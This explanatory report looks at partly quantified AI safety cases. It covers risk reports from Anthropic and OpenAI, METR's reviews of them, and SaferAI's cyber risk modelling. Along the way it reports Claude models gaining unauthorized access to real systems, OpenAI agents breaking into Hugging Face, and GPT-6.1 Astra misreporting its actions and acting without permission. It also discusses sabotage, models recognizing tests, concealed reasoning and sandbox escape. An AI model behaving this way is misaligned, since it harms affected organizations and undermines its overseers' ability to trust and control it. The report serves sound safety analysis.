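# Partly quantified AI safety cases: how risks with numbers and risks without them combine in a decision

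## What is a safety case, and what does it mean to quantify only part of it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers have written safety cases for decades in fields where a failure can kill people. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers, hospitals and other industries followed later. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to use safety cases too. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star", and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists them among the processes the company has introduced.

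A partly quantified safety case gives numerical estimates for some of its risks or claims and only verbal judgements for the rest. For example, a developer can count how many hacking exercises a model solves. The chance that the model will seriously mislead the people who run it is much harder to estimate numerically, so the developer is likely to describe it in words. A board or a regulator then has to make one yes-or-no decision based on both the numbers and the verbal judgements.

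### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into four components. The objectives state what "safe enough" means, the arguments explain why the system meets them, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are in place. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. One sample objective in the paper defines unacceptable risk as a probability of 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. In the older industries, the safety case also follows a system from early design to decommissioning, and Feakins and colleagues criticize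 the AI literature for concentrating on release.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how the parts of a safety case fit together, using cybersecurity as an example. It sets out an inability argument, which is an argument that a model lacks the skill to do serious harm even without safeguards. The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. A decomposition step splits this claim into two subclaims. The first is that the system would give attackers no uplift with conventional attacks in any realistic setting (uplift is the increase in a person's chance of causing harm, or in the harm done, that comes from using the AI system). The second is that the system poses no risk of novel attacks, which are unlike anything defenders know. Together, the subclaims cover every attack by definition, since any attack is either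 conventional or novel.

The developer supports the claim about conventional attacks with increasingly concrete claims. It first lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target, such as a technical non-expert who finds and exploits vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. It then replaces the claim about real attacks with a claim about proxy tasks, here capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must find a hidden string in a practice system. The claim about proxy tasks rests on a test result. These steps depend on side-claims, which are conditions that must hold for the steps to work. For example, the exercises must resemble real attacks closely enough, and the testers must have drawn out everything the model can do.

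Nobody can write a test for an attack that nobody has thought of. To support the claim about novel attacks, the developer instead offers evidence that it monitors for new threats, will revise the safety case if it finds one, and can take the system offline quickly. Goemans and colleagues identify two defeaters for this argument (reasons why a claim or step might be wrong). A new kind of attack could cause harm before monitoring catches it, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw its own product.

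Feakins and colleagues object that this branch jumps from evidence to claim with no argument in between. That seems fair. An emergency protocol shows at most that harm would stop at some point, which is a good deal less than "no risk". Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had already sketched what might fill the gap. In their hypothetical version, the developer detects a novel attack and takes the model offline within seven days; no past novel attack has cost more than $1 billion in the seven days after its detection; so an AI-enabled one will not either. They do not present this as a strong argument, and it is useful mainly for showing where doubt can enter:

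- A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim directly. Evidence that staff would ignore the emergency protocol under pressure would do this to the side-claim that drills are realistic.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example by showing that the records of past losses are poor.
- An undercutting defeater leaves the evidence alone and attacks the inference. Past attacks by humans may be no guide to what an AI-enabled attack would cost.

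So even within a single domain, the safety case is only partly quantified. It relies on test scores for conventional attacks and on protocols for novel ones. Goemans and colleagues also stated the top-level claim in words. They chose "unacceptable" over a numerical threshold because they believed that nobody can yet reliably evaluate frontier AI against a number, and that tying test scores to one would suggest rigour that does not exist.

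### Four different things called quantification

A developer who has "quantified" a risk may have produced a capability score, the probability of one step in a harm scenario, a risk estimate, or a level of confidence in a claim. People easily confuse these, partly because any of them can appear as a percentage.

A capability score is a model's result on a benchmark or test. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. The model also completed a simulated 32-step takeover of a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither figure is the chance of a successful attack on a real company. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms,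 so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target. AISI reported that a newer version of the model completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts the following month, though with only ten attempts each time, some of that gap may be luck.

The probability that a single step of an attack succeeds is closer to a measure of real-world risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to develop and deploy malware successfully against a large company. The experts started from a baseline of 25% without AI. They estimated 30–35% with the models available in early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that had mastered the whole benchmark. But malware is only one of six components in that scenario, along with the number of attackers,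 the number of attempts, the success of the initial phishing, what the attackers manage to do once inside, and the economic damage. The 30–35% applies only if the phishing has already worked and the attacker already has access to the model's capabilities. It isn't tied to any period of time or amount of harm. Even a small percentage could mean a lot of damage if thousands of groups attempt the attack, while there is no risk if nobody does.

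A risk estimate supplies what is missing there. It is a probability, or a distribution, for a stated harm over a stated period. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built estimates for nine attack scenarios out of four factors. Stripped of the uncertainty around each factor, the structure is:

expected annual damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack

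Every factor is uncertain, so the researchers repeatedly drew random values for each and obtained a spread of totals for each scenario. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without them. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. Even reliable estimates would fit only some thresholds. For example, expected damage in dollars a year can't be used to check whether a system meets an objective that Buhl and colleagues would state as the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 deaths.

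Confidence is the degree of belief, expressed as a probability, that a claim in the safety case is true. Doubt is one minus confidence. Suppose reviewers are 95% confident that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Their 5% doubt is the probability they assign to the claim being false, which would mean the risk is larger than anyone should accept. It doesn't specify how much larger, and it isn't the probability of a cyberattack. The 95% also doesn't measure the model's skill, since reviewers could have little confidence in a safety claim about a weak model that nobody had tested properly. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, a report on one method for building and checking safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) stress that such figures are subjective judgements, preferably reached by consensus among assessors. Assessors can use test results to inform these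 figures, but no test produces them on its own.

### A probability inside the claim, and the probability that the claim is true

Confidence in a claim is hardest to distinguish from a risk estimate when the claim itself contains a probability. Barrett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun for tomorrow. She has been wrong one time in twenty when predicting sun, so she can say she is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes how reliable her forecasts are. If she had predicted a 70% chance of sun, the 70% would be part of the forecast, and one could still ask how much to trust it.

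Bloomfield and Rushby call these internal and external assessment. In an internal assessment, the top claim includes a probability, and the evidence and subclaims involve probabilities too. For some nuclear systems, for example, engineers argue that a safety device will fail on demand no more often than a stated rate. In an external assessment, the top claim includes no probability ("the system is correct"), and the assessors attach their degree of belief to it. The cyber template's top claim includes no probability, so any probability that reviewers attach to it is external.

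Barrett and colleagues describe two strategies a developer can use to handle uncertainty in a safety case. The developer can make a strong claim, such as that the system poses no cyber risk, and accept that confidence in it may be lower. Or the developer can make a weaker claim, such as that the probability of cyber harm above some number of billions of dollars is no more than a stated percentage, and hope for higher confidence. Belief that the deployed system will be safe depends on both the probability in the claim and the confidence in the argument, but Barrett and colleagues don't specify the function that combines them.

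A decision-maker needs to know both the risk a developer claims and how confident reviewers are in that claim. Suppose a developer claims that the chance of a certain loss is at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and reviewers are 95% confident in the claim. They think that if it is false, the true chance is more like 1 in 100. The possibility that the claim is false then adds 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000 a year, to the risk. That is five times the figure in the claim, so someone who read only the claim would miss most of the risk. Working out a credible level of confidence for a whole argument, with its dozens of claims, is harder, and it may not be possible.

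The two probabilities correspond loosely to two kinds of uncertainty. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish uncertainty in the world (aleatoric), such as how many sensors will fail during a mission, from uncertainty about the world (epistemic), such as whether the evidence for some property is conclusive. In the malware scenario, uncertainty in the world includes whether a particular criminal group succeeds on a particular day. If we don't know whether its chance of success is 30% or 60%, that is uncertainty about the world, and better studies could narrow the range without making any single attempt more predictable. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety case could put uncertainty in the world inside the claim and express uncertainty about the world as confidence in that claim. The division may be less clear for AI misuse, because the number of attackers and their habits are both variable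 and poorly known.

### Qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative judgements

A qualitative judgement describes a level of risk in words, such as "low" or "unacceptable", without assigning them a defined probability. Two readers can therefore agree on the word but disagree about the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, the failed US-backed landing in Cuba in 1961, where officials interpreted "fair chance" differently and the confusion contributed to the failure.

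A semi-quantitative judgement places the risk in an ordered category with some tie to numbers. The category might be a likelihood score from 1 to 5, or a band labelled "low" that the developer defines as between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a year. A defined band gives an upper and a lower limit, but a score alone gives only a ranking, since a hazard that scores 4 need not be twice as likely as one that scores 2. A quantitative judgement gives a probability or a distribution for a defined harm and period.

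A safety case may contain many figures without estimating risk. The cyber template, for example, uses precise test scores to support a conclusion that contains no number. A judgement can also be numerical when its evidence is not, as in the malware study, which reported experts' opinions as percentages.

### An invented example: Model M

A simple example makes it easier to compare ways of handling the mixture. The figures in it are invented and describe no real system.

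A developer wants to release Model M and has identified three hazards, which it defines by the same level of harm. Cyber misuse means that people use the model in cyberattacks that do that much harm. Deception means that the model causes that much harm by misleading its developers or users about its actions, aims or abilities. Large-scale misuse covers harmful uses such as campaigns to manipulate public opinion, but excludes cyberattacks to avoid counting them twice.

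| Hazard | The developer's judgement |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 1 to 4 in 10,000 a year |
| Deception | "low" |
| Large-scale misuse | "low" |

The developer's risk threshold is 1 in 1,000 a year. It will not release the model if the total probability of harm at the defined level from any of the three hazards is higher than that. The range for cyber misuse reflects the developer's uncertainty about the true annual probability. The developer has given no range for the other two hazards, and has not said what probability "low" means or whether it means the same probability in both rows.

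## Which risks do AI developers put numbers on, and what have outside reviewers said?

Real safety documents are similar to the table for Model M. Developers report test scores for what a model can do, but describe in words how likely it is to mislead or sabotage them. They usually state the overall conclusion in words too.

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has published a series of these documents. The first was *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Sabotage here means that a model, on its own initiative, tampers with an organization's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. In February 2026, Anthropic published a *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and a *Risk Report* (2026) that also covers other threats. A second *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August.

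These are not strictly safety cases. Bowman and colleagues called theirs a "risk report" because "safety case" might imply that they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. They only described the level of risk they saw, which was "very low", so readers have to look elsewhere for a risk threshold.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which includes deception by a model. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI says it estimates severity and probability for every category except harmful manipulation. It is still working out an approach to manipulation, and it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than tests beforehand.

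The framework expresses these estimates mainly as tiers of capability. A Tier 2 model for CBRN, for example, can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The tier definitions don't include the probability of an incident. OpenAI also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement, so the scale is least settled for deception and manipulation.

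To place a model in a tier, OpenAI first runs tests and compares the scores with levels it has set in advance. A high score means only that the model may have reached the tier. Staff then consider other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, and decide by "holistic judgment". OpenAI treats the abilities it finds in one round of testing as a lower bound on what users might achieve. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Crossing a threshold brings stricter safeguards, so a risk can affect OpenAI's decision even when there is no number for it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends those safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice.

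Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, sets alert thresholds for a model's capabilities. When a test shows that a model has reached one, company bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council review the plan for responding and decide whether it is good enough to approve.

| Document | Measured results | What the developer judges in words | How it reaches the overall conclusion |
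|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sabotage report, February 2026 | Alignment and sabotage tests; a 0–100 score for each training environment | Four general claims and eight routes to catastrophe | The authors weigh the claims together: "very low but not negligible" |
| Anthropic, Risk Report, February 2026 (automated research) | Answers to a staff survey | Risk of catastrophe from automated research | The authors infer "very low" |
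| Anthropic, Risk Report, August 2026 (misalignment) | Capability and alignment tests | Chain of claims such as "unlikely" and "likely to be mitigated" | The argument points to "very low"; the authors choose "low" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Tests compared with preset levels | Capability tiers, some of them provisional | "Holistic judgment" |
| OpenAI, training and deployment, November 2026 | Tests of containment and of how well monitors catch bad behaviour | Whether the combined protections are sufficient | A safety review at each stage |
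| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Tests for alert thresholds | Adequacy of the response plan | Approval by company councils |

### How Anthropic's misalignment rating moved

In October 2025 Bowman and colleagues rated the risk of sabotage "very low, but not fully negligible". They looked mainly at Claude Opus 4 and at evidence from before late August. They were moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and that it could not reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. They didn't think these two points were enough, so they also examined the most plausible routes to a catastrophe one at a time.

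Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 nearly the same rating in February 2026, "very low but not negligible", although it was a more capable model. Anthropic based the rating on four claims:

- Its training methods are relatively unlikely to produce a model with coherent dangerous goals.
- Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
- Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests.
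- Opus 4.6 has limits in reasoning out of sight and in carrying out long plans, and these make ambitious harm very difficult while safeguards are in place.

Anthropic wrote that none of the first three claims could on its own rule out dangerous goals, but that together they made the chance of such goals "very low". It reached this conclusion by judgement, without a calculation.

In one case, Anthropic tried to put a number on an intuition. Its researchers believed that the tasks they used for reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for success) were too narrow to encourage a model to seek power, but they had no precise definition of "narrow" that they could check. So they gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, extensive information about each training environment and asked it to score the concern from 0 to 100. No environment scored above 18. The ranking is reassuring because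 it suggests that no environment stood out as alarming. But the scores can't be converted into a risk estimate, because nobody knows how likely an environment with a score of 18 is to produce a power-seeking model.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised the rating to "low" for the threat model, by then called "misalignment in high-stakes settings". Misalignment here means, roughly, reasoning in the model that a well-informed person would find unethical or clearly objectionable. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in a misconfigured environment that had left them connected to the internet.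 Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models that it had described in earlier documents: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

Anthropic already knew about these tendencies, but now they had affected real organizations. According to a news report on Webull, Anthropic said that its existing arguments would probably still support "very low", and that it chose the more cautious rating because it was less certain. In safety-case terms, the estimate inside the argument stayed about the same while confidence in the argument fell. The rating combines both in a single word, so someone who saw only the new rating could not tell whether Anthropic thought the models were more dangerous or trusted its own reasoning less.

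In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agrees that "low" is the right rating given that uncertainty. He also points out that Anthropic couldn't have justified "very low", because it rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". If that risk is part of the total and "low" means the same thing in both places, the total can't be lower than "low". The objection seems correct, and it is easy to miss when the components have no numbers.

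### Saturated tests and changing thresholds

The August report also covers automated research and development (R&D), the risk that AI systems take over research work and speed up progress dangerously. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic kept this risk at "low" but with less conviction, because its best task-based evaluations had saturated. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that its results no longer distinguish between them. Saturation matters most when a developer argues that a model lacks some dangerous ability, because a low score is good evidence for that argument, while a score near the maximum puts no upper limit on what the model can do. The developer then has to rely on staff opinions, indirect measures or a harder test. As models improve, a risk can therefore move from the measured part of a safety case to the part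 that rests on judgment.

Accounts of this rating's history don't quite match. ai.rud.is says the "low" rating is unchanged, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, says Anthropic argued for "very low" in February. The rating may have changed in April, when Anthropic published a separate risk update for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Some measurements in the August report still distinguish between models, but two of them differ on how large an advance Model 2 is. Anthropic uses Model 2 internally and does not plan to release it. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, thezvi reports 62.8% for Model 2, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, which suggests a large advance. On a general capability index, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, which he reads as about a month of progress. He suspects that the index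 understates Model 2 because Anthropic built the model for internal research and left out some general skills. Both scores measure capability, so Anthropic's staff have to judge how much risk they imply.

Anthropic also reworded two of the thresholds it judges its models by. The threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons now depends on whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. thezvi calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways in which a model could help. Rewording a threshold may change whether a model meets it, but readers can't tell how far the threshold has moved as easily as they could if it had changed from, say, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500.

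### The contractor traffic

Anthropic runs automated filters, called classifiers, that are meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It also pays contractors, through outside vendors, to chat with its models and give feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on these chats. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a total of around 133 million exchanges by roughly 50,000 people.

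The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that Anthropic accepted chats for 11 months with its bioweapons filters off because of a setting intended for its own employees. The setting switched off both blocking and logging, so the traffic never reached the monitoring systems. Separately, several contractors found a way to obtain a key to models including Mythos Preview, which ran without the biological filters for about two weeks. When Anthropic discovered the wider gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search the old conversations, which flagged 1,197 transcripts, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. The company examined 62 closely and found no clear malicious use.

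These counts are precise, but none is a risk estimate. The 133 million exchanges measure exposure, and presumably nearly all of them had nothing to do with weapons. The finding of no clear misuse depends on how reliably Claude Sonnet 5 recognizes dangerous conversations, especially when the user disguises their purpose. A search that missed half of the dangerous conversations could still find no clear misuse.

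Anthropic's February report did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. After learning that a safeguard behind its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons had been missing for part of the traffic, Anthropic retroactively raised the rating, though only to "low", ai.rud.is reports. Nobody had found any harm, but Anthropic concluded that other problems it didn't know about had also become more likely. That inference is sensible, and it applies beyond biological risk because the same monitoring systems support claims elsewhere in Anthropic's reports.

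### METR's review of the sabotage report

Anthropic asked METR to review several of these documents. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It also found significant problems with the rigour of the analysis for eight of the 15 claims it assessed, including the overall conclusion. METR used "significant" for problems that created real uncertainty about a claim without overturning the report's main conclusion.

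METR had two major objections. The first concerned the alignment tests, the measured part of the report. METR accepted that these tests had found no evidence of coherent dangerous goals, but it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 could not have hidden such goals from them. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, including some designed to tempt the model into misbehaving. Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often Opus 4.6 recognized these as tests, or how that changed its behaviour. Evaluation awareness is an undercutting defeater because even accurate test results may be a poor guide to what the model does when it thinks the situation is real. METR also knew of some low-severity misbehaviour that the assessment had not caught, and suspected there was more.

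The second objection concerned the upper limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own. The safety argument needed this limit, but few measurements supported it, and Anthropic's main evidence was a small survey of its employees. METR doubted that such a survey would reliably catch new and worrying abilities. It wanted testable predictions about which long tasks the model could and could not complete. Anthropic had also tested the model's ability to conceal its reasoning, but had not used strong methods, such as extra training, to bring that ability out.

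METR treated several other gaps as minor, but one of them matters a good deal for a partly quantified argument. Anthropic had never specified how often, or in what way, a model would have to misbehave before this counted as a sign of dangerous goals. Without such a criterion, it is unclear how a measured rate of misbehaviour should affect the verbal rating. Even if testers found that the rate had doubled, Anthropic could still rate the risk "very low" without contradicting its own argument.

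Some of the numbers also had problems. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with this test had methodological flaws and that Opus 4.6's true performance was probably lower than the reported score. This made METR slightly less worried about the model's ability to sabotage, but slightly more worried that other experiments contained unnoticed errors. Scoring had also failed for 4% of the training environments. Anthropic's staff did a basic check of those environments by hand, which largely satisfied METR.

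METR based its agreement partly on evidence from outside the report. By the time of the review, Opus 4.6 had been publicly available for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new demonstration of ability, and METR wrote that it would otherwise have been less confident in its conclusion. This is reasonable evidence, but it depends on people noticing incidents. Anthropic later disclosed that an early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in a security incident in January 2026, before the sabotage report came out. The company found it only in August, because its first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests with internet access. The incident happened during an evaluation, so it doesn't contradict what METR wrote about public use, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed for seven months even by the company that holds the transcripts.

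### METR's review of the automated-R&D section

METR was harsher about the section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic judged that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in some field. METR did not think the section adequately supported this conclusion.

Most of the criticism concerned a survey of Anthropic staff about their use of the model. METR thought that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor. Its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions of this kind. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", which could make a noticeable difference in a small sample. The survey counted people's opinions, so the weakness lay in a judgement that Anthropic presented as a number.

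Another gap was in what Anthropic chose to assess. It concentrated on whether a model could fully automate R&D, but METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before then, which could contribute to the same danger. Assessing full automation more precisely would not have filled this gap.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated R&D was very low, because its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do R&D in key fields and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated one of them. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic planned to revise the section on this risk, so METR wrote a second version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to account for the expected changes. METR still did not think that the section adequately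 supported the conclusion.

So the conclusion was probably right, but the argument for it was inadequate. This flaw makes no difference to a board that only wants to know whether to release Opus 4.6, but it is a problem for a regulator who wants to rely on the developer's reasoning next time, because METR had to supply the decisive evidence itself. Feakins and colleagues objected that the cyber template jumped from evidence to claim, and the same objection applies here. A staff survey can contribute to an argument about catastrophic risk, but Anthropic still had to explain why the answers implied that the risk was very low.

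The value of outside review also depends on how much access reviewers get. Three METR staff later examined the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions during that process. They expect different terms in future, after an announcement by Anthropic about independent evaluators. A reviewer with only the developer's document can find gaps in the reasoning, but needs further access to discover that a test had methodological flaws, as METR did with SHADE-Arena, or that a filter had been off for months.

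### OpenAI's safety cases for training

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. That September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This partly answers another criticism by Feakins and colleagues, that work on AI safety cases concentrates on release. The guidelines apply during training, when a model may already be able to do damage.

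The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main technical safeguards. Some can be measured. Developers should track how often a model recognizes that it is being tested, set specific thresholds that block the training run, and have a live monitoring system that catches a high proportion of misaligned actions. Other safeguards are requirements that a developer either meets or doesn't, such as storing records of the model's actions in a form that nobody can alter. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to write reasoning that merely looks acceptable. Developers should also repeatedly let partly trained models attack the sandbox, the closed environment in which training takes place, so that staff can find and close gaps.

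Whether to go ahead with a training run remains a judgement. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports OpenAI's proposal that several senior managers should review each safety case and that each should be able to veto the run. These reviewers include the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of a run should answer for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

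The veto rule is one way to handle different kinds of evidence without adding them up. A head of safety who finds the case against deception too weak can stop the run, however good the containment results look. But all of the reviewers work for the company, and although any one of them can object, the rule does not specify how strong the evidence needs to be.

By November, OpenAI was also requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It described three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. During research, OpenAI does not yet fully rely on a model's alignment, so it depends on sandboxes, monitoring and a ban on live internet access. Strong models try to break out of the sandboxes, and staff can observe whether they succeed. As a model gains wider access, it could do more harm to the public,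 and the safety argument depends more on its alignment, which is much harder to measure.

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of test results on deception, according to press coverage that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had or hadn't taken. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission. A clear decline on a relevant test was enough reason to withhold the model, without an estimate of the probability of a catastrophe. It would be harder to justify a release in the same way, because a model that deceives its users less than its predecessor may still deceive them too often, and it may behave better in tests because it recognizes them.

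OpenAI has since proposed that developers across the industry be required to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing agreed levels of capability, according to an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to the summary, the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

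### What the EU Code of Practice permits

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows this mixture of numbers and words. It asks developers to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative, so a word such as "moderate" can count as an estimate. Developers can express it as a risk score, a matrix of likelihood and impact, a probability distribution or in another adequate format. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of its arrangements under the Code.

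The Code is stricter about the levels developers use to decide whether a risk is acceptable. It calls for measurable risk tiers defined by a model's capabilities, and developers may add risk estimates or other metrics. This helps explain why OpenAI's framework describes what a model can do at each tier but gives no probability of harm. A developer can measure whether a model finds unknown software flaws without help, but the number of resulting deaths depends on attackers and defenders it can't test.

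One good reason for this flexibility is that developers might invent a probability for deception if the Code required one for every risk. But the flexibility also allows two companies to write "low" for very different levels of risk. The Code's rule on format would not require the developer of Model M to state what probability it means by "low".

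## How is a benchmark score turned into an estimate of risk?

A capability tier such as OpenAI's does not include the probability of an incident. To get from a test score to a probability, someone has to work out what attackers could do with a model that scores that well. Engineers in nuclear power and aviation have long built risk models of this kind, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that their use in frontier AI is still limited.

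SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, has made a detailed attempt to turn benchmark scores into risk estimates. Its researchers started with cyberattacks because AI already adds to that risk and the losses are comparatively easy to express in numbers.

### The March 2025 pilot

In their pilot study on malware, Murray and colleagues used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 capture-the-flag exercises. As a measure of each exercise's difficulty, they used its "first solve time", the time the fastest human team needed to solve it. They picked five exercises with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed with its malware if this were the hardest exercise the group's AI model could solve.

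The estimate of 40–65% for a model that masters Cybench comes from five people. The researchers invited 20 people to the two-hour workshop. Seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two of them for misreading the questions. The experts had 15 minutes per exercise to read about it, write down an estimate, discuss it and revise it.

Those five had worked in two separate groups, which disagreed. On the second-hardest exercise, the three experts in one group settled on 55–60%, while the two in the other both settled on 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a lot. The second group thought the exercises were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware development involves many connected problems at once. This disagreement accounts for much of the width of the final range. One expert in the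 first group moved from 40% to 55% on the same exercise after a discussion with the other two, who had started at 55% and 60%. That expert may have learned something from them or may simply have gone along with them.

### From one step to whole attacks

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) extended the approach to whole attacks. In the companion cyber study, Murray and colleagues used this methodology to produce the estimates for nine attack scenarios.

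The researchers first chose nine scenarios, each combining an attacker, a target and a method of attack. Existing classifications of these give 560 possible combinations. The researchers favoured attacks with a track record and removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. The nine scenarios range from phishing by an amateur, who redirects a company's invoice payments, to the theft of weapon designs by a leading state's cyber unit. The others include ransomware attacks on small and large companies and sabotage of small and large power utilities. The researchers measure all harm in US dollars.

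They then break each scenario into its four factors (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) and split the chance of success further, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every step does:

probability of success = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Next they estimate the baseline, which is the risk when attackers have no useful help from AI. They draw on police and government reports, security companies' data and past cases, and an expert reviews each scenario. In the scenario of ransomware against a small company, the baseline chances are 60% for getting into the network, 50% for running malicious code, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 65% for spreading to other machines, 80% for encrypting the data and about 30% for getting the victim to pay.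 Multiplied together, these give an attack about a 3% chance of succeeding at all six steps. The individual figures are uncertain. The range for running malicious code is 20% to 90%, and Murray and colleagues warned that their source material was weak.

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators, measurements of an AI system that give indirect evidence about a factor. The researchers looked at two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI model for scoring. They kept Cybench and BountyBench, which tests whether a model can find, exploit or fix real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

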